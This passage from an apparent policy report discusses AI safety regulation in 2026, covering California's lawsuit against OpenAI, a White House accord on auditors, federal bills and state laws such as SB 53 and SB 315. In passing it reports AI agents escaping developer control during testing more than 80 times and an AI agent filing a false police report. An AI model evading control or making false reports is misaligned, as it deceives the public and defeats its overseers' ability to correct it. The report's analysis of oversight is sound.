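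California used older laws instead. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September as part of an investigation into the attack. In its press release, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Department of Justice said it was also monitoring other AI companies' compliance with state law. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance.

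According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If those figures are right, OpenAI had volunteered about a third of the incidents it knew about, after an attack had already drawn worldwide attention to the problem. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and refused to give investigators details of every incident. No court has ruled on these allegations.

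Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. A court would have to find 400 violations by one defendant to match SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation. But under the older laws, the court could also order OpenAI to change how it runs tests and to surrender profits, which may matter much more to the company than a fine.

Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, so in November Public Citizen and three other private organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair-competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and several later incidents, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police.

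### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, signed an accord with the White House. They agreed to have internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review compliance, but the accord gave no dates. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

The companies agreed to a timetable in December. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

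These deadlines fall a year before the first Illinois audits, but a company can meet them with very little auditing. It could sign a contract on 31 December and have the auditor start the following June, because the timetable sets no date for finishing an audit. The timetable also includes no penalty for missing a deadline. As in Illinois, a company audited against its own internal standards can pass easily if those standards are weak.

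The accord may still have influenced what companies do. OpenAI cited it when it signed agreements with evaluators in November, although Sam Altman's promise to host them came more than two weeks before the accord. The White House can also pressure a company that ignores its promises, as the June export restrictions on Anthropic's models showed.

### Federal bills and state laws

On the day of the accord, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill that would have given federal reviewers access to new models 45 days before release. The voluntary arrangement from June allows access at most 30 days before. The timing fits Maxwell and colleagues' model, in which companies volunteer measures to prevent a law, but it doesn't show that Cruz blocked the bill because of the accord.

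Another Senate bill, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal evaluation programme before release. A developer that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day, so a month's delay in complying would cost at least $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. But the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Mission Local.

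Opponents of state AI laws have tried to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Illinois passed SB 315 despite the administration's strong opposition, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. More states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of agreement among state bills, including one in Michigan, that developers should publish safety frameworks.

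All three state laws allow a developer to follow equivalent federal rules instead of some of the state's own. Illinois accepts federal rules only if they also require independent audits. Congress could bypass that condition by explicitly overriding state law, so a weak federal law could leave less protection than the states now provide. Congress could also require testing before release, which no state does.

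### Objections to legal duties

A law that named a particular test could soon be out of date, because developers release new models every few months. The state laws avoid this by not naming any test. Brookings argues that yearly framework updates, quarterly risk summaries and incident reports keep California's oversight continuous. However, developers write the updates and summaries themselves, so they decide how demanding these are.

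The laws' thresholds can also go out of date. As developers need less computing power to reach a given ability, a dangerous model could be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but any change would require the legislature to act.

Regulators may leave the public unprotected if they wait for better evidence, but they may lock in poor rules if they act early. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because it makes companies supply evidence that can guide later laws. This is a good argument for a modest first law, but SB 53 didn't require a report on the year's most informative incident. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious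 incidents.

Companies may also do only the minimum. Drug trial sponsors missed reporting deadlines for years when they had little reason to fear a fine, and an AI developer could produce the required documents without testing any more carefully. But even the minimum would improve on some past conduct. xAI published the system card for Grok 4, a frontier model, a month late, which would now break Californian law.

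Auditors and state governments both need expertise that is scarce. Illinois auditors must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, but the people with that experience often work for developers or have worked closely with them. If qualified auditors are unavailable, developers may hire consultants who can check paperwork but can't test a model. Delaying the audit requirement until 2028 gives new auditors time to learn, and Levi and colleagues suggest that developers try an audit before then. On the government side, Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

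Legal duties can favour established companies, because the cost of complying doesn't rise in proportion to revenue. A cost of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 0.025% for one earning $20 billion. The state laws reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers from most duties. However, a small company could build a dangerous model, and California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the state may need another law for that.

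In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have required yearly outside audits. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and an audit might have missed the faults in OpenAI's test environment. But some opponents had dismissed the dangers as hypothetical, and the attack has made that objection much weaker. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but after the attack its leaders called for a stronger SB 53.

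### New conduct or existing promises

The legislatures of California and New York both stated in their laws that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. They wanted to make this reporting consistent and extend it to developers that did it poorly or not at all. Much of California's SB 53 therefore requires companies such as Anthropic, which already published a framework and detailed system cards, to keep doing what they did voluntarily.

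Other duties had no close equivalent in the companies' earlier public promises. Developers must now send a state government confidential summaries of risks from internal use, which outsiders rarely saw before. They also face a penalty for materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith. A large developer that weakens its framework must publish its reasons, which Google DeepMind and xAI didn't clearly do in 2025.

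The laws that require the most new conduct have the shortest records. The European Commission gained its powers to enforce Europe's testing duty only in August 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 doesn't require developers to have an auditor until 2028. By then, the six companies in the White House accord should already have hired auditors voluntarily, if they keep to their timetable. SB 315 would still make it harder for them to stop, because a company that dropped its auditor in 2029 would be breaking Illinois law and not just a voluntary commitment.
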